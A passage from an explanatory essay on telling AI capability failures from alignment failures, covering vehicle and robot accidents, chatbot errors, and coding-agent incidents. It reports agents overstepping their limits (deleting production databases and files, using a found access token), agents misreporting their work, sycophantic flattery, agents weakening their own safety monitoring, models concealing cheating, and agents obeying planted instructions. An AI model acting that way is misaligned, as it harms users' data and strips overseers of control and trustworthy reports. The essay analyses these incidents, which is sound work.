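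That figure comes from the company, and any such comparison depends on matching the roads and conditions. It is also an average, so it provides little information about rare situations. The eleven freeway incidents that Waymo reported between October and early November caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not show up in a crash rate. California's regulator nevertheless called the freeway service an imminent hazard, because the cars kept entering places where people were working. Both assessments can be right, since the average measures the harm so far and the regulator was worried about what would happen if a car entered a construction zone at the wrong moment.

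### Industrial robots

Factory robots with much simpler software have killed people for decades. In 1979 a robot at a Ford casting plant in Michigan killed Robert Williams, who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. Its arm hit him from behind. A traditional industrial robot repeats a programmed movement, and nothing in its controller represents a person, so it cannot detect a worker in its path.

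Such a robot literally has no common sense, but it would be strange to blame that for what it did, because an adult who knew only the angles of its joints and the next position in its program would also have moved the arm. Uber's software, by contrast, had measured Herzberg's position several times but failed to infer where she was heading.

With a traditional robot, the people who design and run the workplace supply the relevant common sense. They can fence the robot in, fit a gate that cuts the power when opened, and require workers to lock the power off before a repair. They also have to foresee that someone will be tempted to clear a jam by reaching in without stopping the line. When a worker dies because there was no fence or because the procedure was too slow for anyone to follow, the fault lies in guarding and procedure. The worker may also have made a mistake, but predicting ordinary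 human mistakes is part of the designer's job.

The same reasoning applies to part of the Tempe crash. Uber knew its software was unfinished, but had removed two safeguards, the second operator and Volvo's emergency braking. The software's failure still counts as one of common sense, because the software had information that a factory arm lacks. One death can therefore involve both a commonsense failure by a machine and a separate failure by the people who were supposed to plan for it.

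Guards work without any understanding. A light beam across an opening can stop a robot whether a person, a pallet or a bird interrupts it. The drawback is unnecessary stops, and Uber delayed its car's braking because it feared them. A robot that could tell a person from a pallet would stop less often, but its safety would then depend on getting that judgement right.

Robots that work among people make this choice harder to avoid, because a fence would defeat their purpose. Once a robot has cameras and can detect a person beside it, an adult with the same information would know to be careful, so the robot can fully fail at common sense. Cutting the power may not make it safe either. The roboticist interviewed by Scientific American says that a humanoid robot without power falls over. One that starts to fall has to throw a leg forward very fast to catch itself, which he also considers unsafe.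 He prefers robots with arms and a head on a wheeled base because they are much easier to make safe.

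## Social common sense in chatbots and generated content

A chatbot has no body, so it does harm mainly through what people believe, feel or do after reading its words. The same words can help one reader and hurt another, and the chatbot has to work out from the conversation which kind of reader it has.

Suppose a woman writes to an assistant, "My dad's funeral is on Thursday. Can you make me a playlist for the drive?" Taken alone, the second sentence is a request for driving songs, and "Highway to Hell" is one of the best known. Almost any adult would leave it out. People rarely mention a funeral for no reason, so the adult would use the first sentence to interpret the second. The philosopher Paul Grice described how listeners assume that a remark is relevant and look for a meaning that would make it so. The adult would also infer that the woman is grieving, although she hasn't said so,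 and that a title she might normally laugh at would hurt her this week.

Neither the funeral nor the song would cause offence alone. This woman has mentioned the funeral, unlike the user in Shah and colleagues' example of the joke about death, so a chatbot that included the song would have had all the information it needed but failed to connect it.

### Knowing what someone thinks and using it

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. They often test it by telling children a story in which somebody moves a toy while its owner is out of the room, then asking where the owner will look for it. Many tests of language models copied this format, and a model could pass them by correctly stating what a character believed.

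*SimpleToM* (2024) also tested whether models could use that information. Each of its short stories contains a fact that the main character has no way of knowing. In one, Mary picks up a sealed can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model has to answer whether Mary knows about the mould and predict whether she will pay for the crisps or report them. It is then told that she paid, and has to judge whether that was reasonable.

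OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered about 96 percent of the questions about knowledge, but only 49.5 percent of those about what the character would do and 15.3 percent of those about whether the action was reasonable. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50 percent, so 15.3 percent points to a consistent error. The model most likely rated characters like Mary as unreasonable for ignoring something only the reader had been told. When the researchers gave the model its first answer again and prompted it to reason about the character's state of mind, its scores on the two harder questions rose to 93.5 and 94.7 percent.

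These scores come from 2024 models, and current ones are far more capable. The experiment is still useful because it distinguishes lacking an ability from failing to use it, which an ordinary failure doesn't. GPT-4o could tell what Mary knew, but it usually drew the right conclusion from this only when prompted. The chat assistants that recommended walking to the car wash failed in much the same way. *SimpleToM* also found that performance varied greatly between types of situation, so a model that does well with mouldy food may do badly with a different kind of hidden fact.

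The classification of this failure also depends on the definition used. A better prompt was enough to bring out the ability, so Shah, Varma and colleagues' account of goal misgeneralization suggests that GPT-4o was following the wrong goal. But it is hard to say what goal finding fault with Mary would serve, and most people would say that the model forgot to consider what she knew.

### The man who replaced his salt

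*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His doctors eventually diagnosed bromism, or bromide poisoning.

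The man, who had studied nutrition at college, had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride. He was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium, and decided to cut out chloride as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He recovered during a three-week stay in hospital.

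The doctors never had access to the conversation, so they don't know exactly what ChatGPT told him. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, which the doctors think was probably advice for some other purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what chloride can be replaced with, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning, and it did not ask why they wanted to know. They presume a medical professional would have asked.

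A sensible person might not have done better, because few adults today would know that bromide is poisonous. It was a common ingredient of sedatives and other medicines in the early twentieth century, when bromism may have contributed to as many as 8 percent of psychiatric admissions, but American regulators removed it from use between 1975 and 1989. ChatGPT very probably had the specialist knowledge that bromide is dangerous, so a fairer comparison is with an ordinary adult who happened to know this too.

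Such a person's answer would depend on the question. A chemistry teacher asked only what can replace chloride might well say bromide without thinking further, since the two are chemically similar. If the man had mentioned food or his diet, anyone who knew the danger would have warned him. The doctors' comparison with a medical professional is also a little unfair, because a patient who asks the question in a clinic is clearly asking about health, whereas a chatbot may get the same question from a dieter, a student or someone cleaning a floor.

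Without the conversation, the case is only possible evidence of a commonsense failure by ChatGPT. The doctors' own test is better evidence, because ChatGPT told them that context mattered but didn't take the obvious next step of asking about it. It may have failed to consider that the person might eat the substance. Its training may also have taught it to answer at once, because people tend to prefer a quick answer to a question in return.

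When the case first attracted attention in 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. Such prompts could help whichever explanation is right, but they rely on the user to supply the missing judgement, much as MYCIN relied on the physician.

### The question about bridges

Moore, Grabb and colleagues examined chatbots as therapists in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025). They wrote messages that a client in distress might send. In one, the writer had just lost a job and asked about tall bridges. A good reply would have asked whether the person was safe instead of discussing bridges. Some systems answered the question, including a commercial therapy chatbot that first expressed sympathy about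 the job loss.

The system responded properly to each sentence but missed what they meant together. This is hard to blame on ignorance. The sympathy in the reply shows that the system connected losing a job with being unhappy, and any large language model can explain why a person in despair might ask such a question.

This case fits the definition of a commonsense failure better than the bromide case does, because everybody can see what information the system had. The researchers also gave the same messages to human therapists, who responded appropriately about 93 percent of the time, clearly more often than the chatbots. Therapists are trained, and an untrained adult might respond badly to some of the other messages, which described delusions or hallucinations. But it takes no training to worry about the person who asked about bridges. Some adults might miss the connection if they were reading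 in a hurry, and the writer might have had an innocent reason for asking. But an adult who was unsure could ask whether the person was all right, which would do little harm if the worry was groundless.

The researchers wrote these messages, so no one came to harm in this test. Mengesha and colleagues counted thousands of self-harm cases, which indicates that real cases are common enough to matter, but it is unclear from their count how many involved a hint that the chatbot missed.

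It is less clear what causes these failures. Moore and colleagues also found that chatbots encouraged delusional thinking, and they thought this was probably due to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users and tell them what they want to hear. Sycophancy comes from training, and encouraging a delusion to please the user would be an alignment gap. The reply about bridges could have the same cause, but a model would give the requested facts whether it was trained to please or had simply not noticed the danger.

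### "Tank Day" in South Korea

On 18 May 2026, Starbucks Korea ran an online promotion for a large steel tumbler called the Tank. It named the day "Tank Day" and used a slogan about putting the tumbler down on the desk with a "tak", the Korean word for a thump. In South Korea, 18 May is the anniversary of the 1980 pro-democracy uprising in Gwangju, which the military government crushed with troops, tanks and helicopters. Kim (2026), in *Starbucks Korea called a tumbler ‘SS Tank’ on a military anniversary*, reports that government records put the deaths at about 200 and that activists believe there were many more. The slogan also recalled the death of Park Jong-chol, a student activist whom police tortured to death in 1987. The authorities claimed that he had died after investigators hit a desk with a "tak".

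The public saw the connection at once. Shinsegae, the group that operates Starbucks Korea, cancelled the promotion within hours and dismissed the head of Starbucks Korea. Weekly payments at the chain's shops fell 26.3 percent, according to Inside Retail (2026). All the shops closed early on 22 June so staff could watch a training session on history and social sensitivity.

The record does not establish that AI wrote the offensive slogan or that managers let it through, though people often tell the story that way. The employees responsible told Shinsegae's investigators that they had asked AI for suggestions and had never thought of the anniversary. Malay Mail (2026) adds that it was unclear whether they used those suggestions. The slogan did not go through the company's four stages of approval. By the company's account in Inside Retail, the name and date were settled on 15 April, and the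 online sales team added the slogan on 8 May without telling senior managers.

The managers did approve a Tank Day on 18 May, which was bad enough. Bizhankook's *Approved without even opening the attachment* describes how the proposal went from the person in charge to the team leader, the head of the division and the chief executive. Seven people took part in the approval and none objected. Some never opened the design file, the same mistake the deleting agent made when it didn't look inside the folder. The company also skipped its usual legal review to save time.

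Nobody has published what the employees typed, so it is unclear whether a sensible person would have done better than the AI. If they asked only for a catchy line about a heavy cup, any Korean copywriter might have suggested "tak", because it is an everyday word. If they also gave the product's name and the date, most Korean adults would have seen the problem, judging by the public's reaction. The employees and managers knew the name, the date and the country, and they say they missed the problem too. If they are telling the truth, the incident is better evidence of a commonsense failure by people than by a machine.

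Breen (2026), in *Was the Starbucks Korea 'Tank Day' fiasco caused by AI?*, argues that AI can recognize "tak" as a catchy sound but cannot understand collective memory. He may be right that AI cannot know what it is like to remember a massacre, but a tool can give a warning without feeling anything. The history of Gwangju is well documented, and a current language model asked what 18 May means to Koreans would very probably explain it well. A model asked for a slogan is much less certain to raise the subject unprompted, and *SimpleToM* gives some reason to doubt that it would.

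The case also shows how much social common sense depends on place. Breen notes that in Seattle, where Starbucks has its headquarters, people remember 18 May 1980 for the eruption of Mount St. Helens. The company sold some of the cups as the "SS Tank Tumbler", and Breen hopes it does not use that name in Europe. Age may matter as well. Two of the five employees responsible were in their early twenties and three in their late thirties, and management suggested that their awareness of history fell short of what society expected. Nguyen and colleagues' survey found that people agree less about statements that are not plain and literal, and a double meaning that depends on events in 1980 and 1987 is not plain or literal.

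Some Koreans suspected that the employees were deliberately mocking the dead. Shinsegae's investigation found no evidence of this (The Korea Times, *Shinsegae official questioned over Starbucks Korea's 'Tank Day' promotion*, 2026), but the company admitted that its inquiry was limited because some staff had refused to hand over their phones. In August police raided Starbucks Korea's headquarters (ABC News, *South Korean police raid local Starbucks HQ over controversial marketing campaign*, 2026). They wanted internal documents, phones and chat messages that might show whether anyone had acted on purpose (구, *'탱크데이' 누가 기획했나…경찰, 스타벅스 본사 압수수색*, 2026), but the company's messaging system had already deleted the earliest conversations.

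The police face a similar problem to someone investigating a chatbot. An ignorant employee and a malicious one could have written the same slogan, so the police can't tell from the slogan which of them did. They can at least look for messages sent before the event and question the senders. A language model may be able to explain its answer afterwards, but that explanation is newly generated text and may not describe what produced the answer.

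### When flattery was the fault

One case has a fairly well-known cause, an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The update made ChatGPT absurdly flattering. It praised poor ideas, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

This was goal misspecification, although the replies alone looked like a failure of common sense, since almost any adult knows not to cheer on a friend who is about to do something rash. OpenAI traced the behaviour to changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so their approval in the moment was a poor measure of what was good for them. The company concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal,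 which had been keeping flattery in check.

OpenAI could reach this conclusion because it had two versions to compare. The earlier GPT-4o surely knew about as much about friendship and bad ideas as the new one, yet it flattered people less. The reward had changed far more than the knowledge, so the reward was the likely cause. There is no such comparison for the bromide case or for Tank Day. A user who received one gushing reply could not have identified the cause either, since a model that wrongly guessed the user wanted encouragement could have written the same thing.

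Before the release, a few expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, but its standard evaluations looked good and users in a limited test seemed to like the model. The company gave these results more weight than the testers' unease, which came from their social common sense.

### Why social cases are harder to diagnose

The software in the Cruise crash lacked a physical fact, the position of a woman's body, whereas chatbots mostly lack facts about what people want and how they will react. A chatbot that gets these facts wrong also pursues the wrong thing, so the same error can count as incompetence under one definition and as a wrong goal under another.

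It can also be unclear what the user wanted. The people who gave flattering answers a thumbs-up liked them at the time, but many would have been annoyed to learn later that their business plan was hopeless. A chatbot that flatters them has correctly predicted that they want praise but neglected their wish for an accurate assessment. The Tempe and San Francisco crashes involved no such ambiguity, because Elaine Herzberg and the woman under the taxi plainly did not want a car to hit them.

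Training also makes it hard to separate what a chatbot knows from what it is disposed to do. When people rate a chatbot's answers, the ratings teach it what people want and also dispose it to give the kinds of answer that are rewarded. Uber could give its software a better memory for moving objects without changing what the car was trying to do, but a developer who uses ratings to improve a chatbot's tact will usually change both its knowledge and its dispositions. If raters began to favour chatbots that ask about a person's purpose before suggesting a chemical, the next man who wanted to replace the chloride in his diet would probably get a question first. His doctors could not tell from that question whether the chatbot had understood that he might eat the chemical or had only learned that such questions earn good ratings.

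## Software agents that delete data or exceed instructions

Failures should be easier to diagnose when an agent works on a computer, because the agent leaves a log of the commands it ran, and that log usually includes the user's instructions and complaints. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* draws on 20,574 of these logs from programmers who worked with agents such as Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot between September 2024 and April 2026.

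### What programmers objected to

The sessions came from 1,639 repositories, the folders in which programmers keep a project's code and its history. Some programmers had published their chats along with their code, and others had opted into a tool that logs sessions. The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.4, read each full session and list each episode where the programmer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The model had to quote the session as evidence for each episode.

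The first pass flagged 29,896 episodes, many of them wrongly. The model had flagged agents for things the programmer did not seem to mind, or for not doing something that might have been done outside the chat. A second pass removed nearly half, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and accepted 93 percent as genuine.

The study defines "misalignment" broadly enough to include all of these episodes, so the word covers much more than agents with unwanted goals. In one episode, an agent joined two commands with "&&", which the user's version of the Windows program PowerShell did not accept. The user passed on the error message, and the agent ran the commands separately. Few people would say that this agent was trying to do something its user didn't want. The definition also excludes failures that a programmer repaired without comment or never noticed, because these left no objection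 for the study to find.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| Misread what the programmer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because about 30 percent of episodes have more than one label.

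The largest category seems to have little to do with common sense, since it includes breaking explicit instructions, such as to mark tasks as done only after approval. But one of the study's examples involves an unspoken constraint. A programmer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent changed the settings in a way that destroyed the existing users' data. It then prepared further changes that would have deleted the user accounts again. The study mentions no instruction to keep the data, but according to the study, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss became visible. Almost any adult would assume that changing how people log in shouldn't delete their accounts. Some of the 38.33 percent are therefore commonsense failures, though nobody has counted how many.

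In 44 percent of misreadings, which are a more obvious place to look for failures of common sense, the programmer had left an important gap in the request. One programmer asked whether a web page could be paginated, and the agent made it load more content as the reader scrolled, as a human colleague might have done. The programmer then had to ask how to get to the next page.

Another programmer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was in landscape. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the slides to 4:3, but the programmer wanted the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape. People often ask "why" when they want something changed ("why is the window open?"), so the agent's inference showed some social common sense. But a sensible person who was unsure would have answered the question before editing anything. The agent also described 4:3 as portrait, although a 4:3 slide is wider than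 it is tall.

### Why the agents failed

GPT-5.4 also assigned each episode one or two causes, from a list that two researchers had developed by reading samples.

| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received | 36.49% |
| Cannot be determined from the log | 26.85% |
| The instruction was ambiguous or incomplete | 15.36% |
| Acted before learning enough about the project | 11.11% |
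| Expanded the task beyond the request | 9.47% |
| Lost track of earlier context | 4.30% |
| Followed its own default against an explicit instruction | 2.44% |

The most common cause, assigned to about 74 percent of the broken constraints, is a residual category for cases where the instruction was clear and no more specific explanation fitted. It explains very little, because the agent may have lost the rule among thousands of lines of text, misunderstood it, or given it less weight than finishing the task. The first two would be capability gaps and the third an alignment gap.

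Some of the smaller categories are more informative. Losing track of earlier context is a capability gap, since the agent no longer has the information it needs. Following a default is closer to an alignment gap. For example, agents added extra checks to scripts that programmers had asked them to keep minimal, which suggests that they followed a habit from training despite knowing what the programmers wanted. Only 2.44 percent of episodes are labeled as following a default, but the residual category could contain many more such cases.

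Acting too early, as when an agent deletes a folder without looking inside, was the most common cause of misdiagnosed projects, at 41 percent. In a typical misdiagnosis, a programmer showed an agent error messages that named the faulty files. The agent replied that those files did not exist in the project and blamed old settings, but when the programmer tried again, the same errors appeared. An ordinary adult told that a particular file was faulty would look for it. The agent could have acted too early here too, but GPT-5.4 marked the cause as impossible to determine.

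People found the causes hard to judge too. When the two researchers independently labelled 100 episodes, they chose exactly the same cause or causes in only 65 percent of them, compared with 79 percent for what the agent did. They would also have agreed on some causes by luck. Two people who picked causes at random, in the proportions shown in the table, would agree roughly a quarter of the time. The researchers' agreement beyond chance was therefore about

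(0.65 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.53

on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 matched the answers they settled on after discussion in 72 percent of cases. Some of its errors probably cancel out in the totals, so the order of the larger categories may be about right, but a figure as small as 2.44 percent could be far off.

This is evidence against diagnostic independence, the idea that an investigator can tell which kind of gap caused a failure. Even an expert who knows exactly what an agent did may not know why it did it. The researchers had quotations from the conversation and a fixed list of causes, which is more than a reader of news reports has. They suspect that the question itself is hard, because two different language models agreed on the cause in only 60 percent of episodes.

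### How much damage they did

Most of these failures only wasted effort or reduced trust. Another 8.44 percent did easily reversible damage to the project or a connected system, and only 11 of the 16,118 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent exceeded its explicit authority. One agent finalized a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted work that nobody had saved to it.

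The low number partly reflects how closely the programmers were watching. When the log showed that a problem was resolved, the agent had usually fixed it only after the programmer objected, and it had corrected itself unprompted in only 3 percent of cases. Programmers tend to give larger tasks to agents that run from the command line than to those built into a code editor. The command-line agents broke explicit constraints in 49 percent of their episodes, compared with 32 percent for the editor agents, and more of the damage they did reached systems outside the code.

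Breakdowns became less frequent over the period, but a growing share of them involved broken constraints and inaccurate reports rather than faulty code and misdiagnoses. The researchers suggest that training rewards working code, which is easy to test, more than it rewards keeping to limits or reporting honestly. If so, capability gaps are closing faster than alignment gaps. But forgetting an instruction in a long session would also count as a broken constraint, so part of the rising share may still be due to limited ability.

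### Root causes in public reports

Serious accidents are rare in programmers' logs but make up nearly all public reports. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, part of the ROGUE-AI project, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) sorted 199 reported incidents involving agents by root cause. In the largest group, with 82 incidents, agents obeyed untrusted instructions, meaning text from a source such as a web page or an email that had no right to direct them. Another 27 came from unchecked authority, in which an agent could take a serious action that a human workplace would have restricted or made somebody confirm. In 27 more, agents went beyond the scope of their task, and in 25 they acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or recipient.

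Obeying a planted instruction can be a failure of common sense. A secretary would not send the company's passwords to a stranger who asked for them in a letter. But attackers try to make their instructions look legitimate, and many sensible adults fall for fraudulent emails.

The figure of 82 also reflects what security researchers demonstrate more than how agents usually do harm. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside demonstrations and tests, only two involved planted instructions, while 23 involved a wrong target and 21 unchecked authority. The wrong-target incidents probably include the most commonsense failures, since checking first would have prevented many of them. In the unchecked-authority incidents, the recorded cause is the permissions that people gave the agent. The agent may also have lacked common sense, but each incident is assigned only one root cause, so this would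 not be counted.

### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental and other rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026) that the deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups stored with the database.

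The agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. According to Botcrawl, it then searched files unrelated to the task and found a token, a kind of password, for Railway, the company that hosted the data. It used the token to delete the wrong storage volume.

The agent's instructions included general safety rules from Cursor and from PocketOS. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes Crane as saying that both safeguards "failed simultaneously". The agent apparently assumed that the volume belonged to the staging environment. It could certainly have asked about this before deleting anything, and could presumably have looked it up.

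Two technical safeguards were also missing. The token gave access to far more than the task required, and the backups were stored where the same command could delete them.

Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'*, which takes its title from the agent's explanation, concludes that AI lacks "corporate common sense", the instinct that deleting a database can ruin a business. But a current language model can explain well what happens to a company that loses its bookings. If this was a failure of common sense, the agent probably failed to use that knowledge when it acted.

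Using the token is harder to excuse as a mistake. A contractor who finds the keys to another room in a drawer knows that finding them does not give him permission to use them. The agent may have failed to consider this, or its training may have made it too inclined to get past obstacles, which would be an alignment gap. Its written "confession" cannot establish which explanation is right, because the agent wrote it afterwards.

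### The folder links

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The project analysed historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent had unusually clear instructions to copy the necessary files, make and test the corrections on the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. It had finished ten repair tasks without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing.

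Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The new script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. Its log listed 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were files from the old mirror.

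The agent assumed that everything inside the mirror's folders belonged to the mirror. It could have checked, because Windows can report whether a folder is a junction. But an ordinary adult would probably have made the same assumption. Most people have never heard of junctions, and a list of the files to delete might have looked harmless, since the live files would have appeared to be inside the mirror. Checking for links is a programmer's precaution, so this case mostly falls outside the definition of a commonsense failure, although a careful adult told to protect the originals might have made a backup first.

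The incident is still a good example of harm without an obvious alignment gap. The agent was trying to clear a copy, as the task required, and nothing in the task gave it a reason to touch the originals. Afterwards it told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. A well-meaning but mistaken assistant would probably behave this way, though the behavior doesn't prove good intentions.

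The developer had no up-to-date copy on another computer, and the deletion also damaged the project's local history, which might otherwise have restored the files. A sandbox that blocked the script from reaching anything outside the mirror would have prevented the loss, but Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not work on Windows without an extra Linux component. This account comes only from the developer. Nobody has independently confirmed the number of lost files, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes the Reddit post as deleted.

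### William Baude's lecture notes

The request in the third case was much simpler. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in his old constitutional law notes, according to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026). He came back from lunch to a message in which Claude admitted to a mistake, as Govorit Moskva's *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго* reports from the chat he published. Claude had deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus.

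Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, dates the deletion to 4 November. Baude got the files back because Dropbox, which stored them, keeps earlier versions that Claude could not reach. Nothing required Claude to ask before deleting. The request gave no reason to delete anything, and a person would need no knowledge of law or computers to realize that the notes should still exist once they had new page numbers.

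Judged by its result, this is therefore the clearest commonsense failure of the four, but the published accounts do not explain why Claude deleted the files. It may have made corrected copies and then removed the originals as leftovers before checking that the copies were complete. It may have treated tidying up as part of the job, or a faulty command may have deleted files it meant to keep. The last would be closer to a software fault than to a lack of common sense. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes an apology in which Claude blamed its "own carelessness", but that would fit any of these explanations. Choosing between them would take repeated trials on copies of the files.

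### The Terraform deletion

Claude Code deleted another live system earlier in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers production setup including its database and snapshots* reports that DataTalks.Club, a site that offers courses in data engineering and related subjects, lost two and a half years of records. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, wanted a second website to share the same servers. Claude sensibly advised him to keep the two separate, but he decided this was not worth the cost and trouble.

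Grigorev managed the servers with Terraform, a program that builds cloud systems from a written description and keeps a record of what it has built. He had changed computers and left this record on the old one. Without the record, Terraform treated the existing servers as missing and began to create duplicates. He stopped the process, told Claude to remove the duplicates, and supplied the old record. Claude then ran "terraform destroy", which deleted everything in the record, including the live database.

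Claude apparently assumed that the record covered only what it was supposed to remove. It could have read the record first, or had Terraform list everything the command would delete. Grigorev could also have stopped the command. The database had no effective protection against deletion, and its automatic backups were deleted with it. Grigorev later added deletion protection and decided to run destructive commands himself.

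The usual reason for such advice is that keeping two systems apart limits the damage that work on one can do to the other. Claude had probably learned this rule but did not apply it when the danger arose. Wang and colleagues label the incident "wrong target". By the intention criterion it was a mistake, because Claude was trying to remove duplicates that Grigorev wanted removed. If having learned the rule is enough to count as knowing it, the incident looks more like misalignment under the "intrinsic reasons" definition.

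If Claude had refused to put both sites on the same servers, it might have saved the database, but it would have overruled its user on a decision that was his to make. Claude could have accepted his decision and taken more care because of it, as a builder might after a client rejects a safer design.

### Copies beyond the agent's reach

All four cases involved Claude models. This alone doesn't show that Claude models make such errors more often than their competitors, because the cases came from users' posts and the press, and nobody knows how many similar tasks each company's agents finish without trouble.

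How much data was permanently lost depended largely on whether a copy survived somewhere the agent could not delete it. Dropbox had Baude's files, Amazon's support staff restored Grigorev's database within about a day, and Railway helped PocketOS recover its data, according to the AI Incident Database. Only the developer in September had no recent copy elsewhere. A separate backup, like keeping the household rubbish for a week, allows recovery even if nobody knows why the agent made the mistake. Backups do not help against some other harms, such as disclosure. Wang and colleagues mention coding agents that put companies' internal screenshots in public repositories.

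A developer may be unable to explain what its agents did even when it has access to their records. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. It said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

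## Tests for telling the two kinds of failure apart

An investigator can rerun a software agent's accident by restoring the files, starting the same model with no memory of what happened, and changing one thing at a time. Four tests are useful: asking the model separately whether the act would do harm, supplying the fact it seemed to lack, changing its incentives, and repeating the task many times. Each can give a result that fits both a capability gap and an alignment gap, so they work best together.

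### Asking whether the act would do harm

Suppose the household robot has thrown away the passport. An investigator describes the table to the same model in a new session and asks what would happen if the passport went out with the rubbish. If the model mentions no problem, it probably lacked the knowledge, which is a capability gap. If it describes the weeks of trouble that would follow, the robot had the knowledge but either failed to use it or gave it too little weight.

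Most current language models would answer correctly, so asking usually only rules out ignorance. The question also makes the task easier, because it singles out the passport from everything else on the table and raises the possibility of harm. In *SimpleToM*, GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly when asked whether Mary knew the crisps were mouldy, but often failed to take this into account when answering a different question that depended on it.

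A correct answer can also be uninformative, because the model may have learned that people who ask whether something is harmful usually expect to hear that it is. The investigator should therefore ask about throwing away the takeaway cartons as well as the passport, and count the answers as evidence only if they differ. The description should include only what the robot could have seen. If the passport was under a napkin, the investigator should not mention it, because the robot did not have that information when it acted.

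### Supplying the missing fact

The investigator can also add the fact to the task and run it again. In *Butter-Bench*, the models stopped driving the robot down the stairs once the researchers told them it had wheels, which is good evidence that they had failed through ignorance. If the behaviour stays the same, a wrong goal becomes more likely, but so does a second missing fact or a faulty tool.

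Telling the agent the missing fact is an imperfect test, because people rarely mention a fact for no reason. A user who tells a disk-cleaning agent that a folder holds the only copy of some photographs is also hinting that the agent should keep it. An agent that cared only about freeing space and obeying instructions would take the hint, so its improvement wouldn't prove that it had been ignorant. A better test would put the fact where the agent might come across it anyway, such as in a backup log that lists the folder as never copied. If the agent reads the log and still deletes the folder, it had the fact, though it may not have realized that the photographs would be lost for good.

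The new fact may also just make the agent more cautious. Li and colleagues guarded against a similar problem with the gift-card version of the car wash question. The equivalent check here is to include a second folder that really is junk. If the agent now refuses to delete either folder, it has become more cautious without getting better at telling them apart.

### Changing the incentives

Another test keeps the facts the same and changes what pushes the agent towards the harmful act. A developer can retrain the model without a reward that looks suspicious. A user can only change the prompt, for example by removing a line that tells the agent to leave the folder tidy. If the harm stops, the agent was able to avoid it. OpenAI's comparison of two versions of GPT-4o came close to this test, which is why the cause of the flattery is fairly well known.

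Pressure can cause honest mistakes too. A person in a hurry is more likely to keep the envelope and throw away the letter, and an agent told to finish quickly has less time to look inside folders. If it stops deleting files when the user removes the word "quickly", it may only have needed more time. Removing the line about tidiness is more informative, because it doesn't change how much time the agent has. When Claude sent a picture of a confidential document in *Butter-Bench*, it believed its battery was low. Repeating the request with a full battery would help show whether pressure contributed.

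If a new prompt doesn't change the agent's behaviour, there may still be an alignment gap, because a habit from training can survive a new prompt, as some coding agents' habit of adding extra checks to scripts did. Retraining has a stronger effect, but it changes more than the incentive, because ratings that reward caution also teach the model what people want to keep. Retraining can also hide the fault. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a finding that penalizing models for reasoning about how to cheat can lead them to conceal the behaviour.

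### Repeating the task

A person who wants to get rid of some papers will throw them out whenever there is a chance, while a person who does it by accident will usually get it right. *The Hot Mess of AI* turns this intuition into a measurement. It uses a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average result and the correct one. Variance is how widely the separate runs scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate these by training a model many times over, but *The Hot Mess of AI* takes one trained model and runs it repeatedly on the same task. It then defines

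error-incoherence = variance / error

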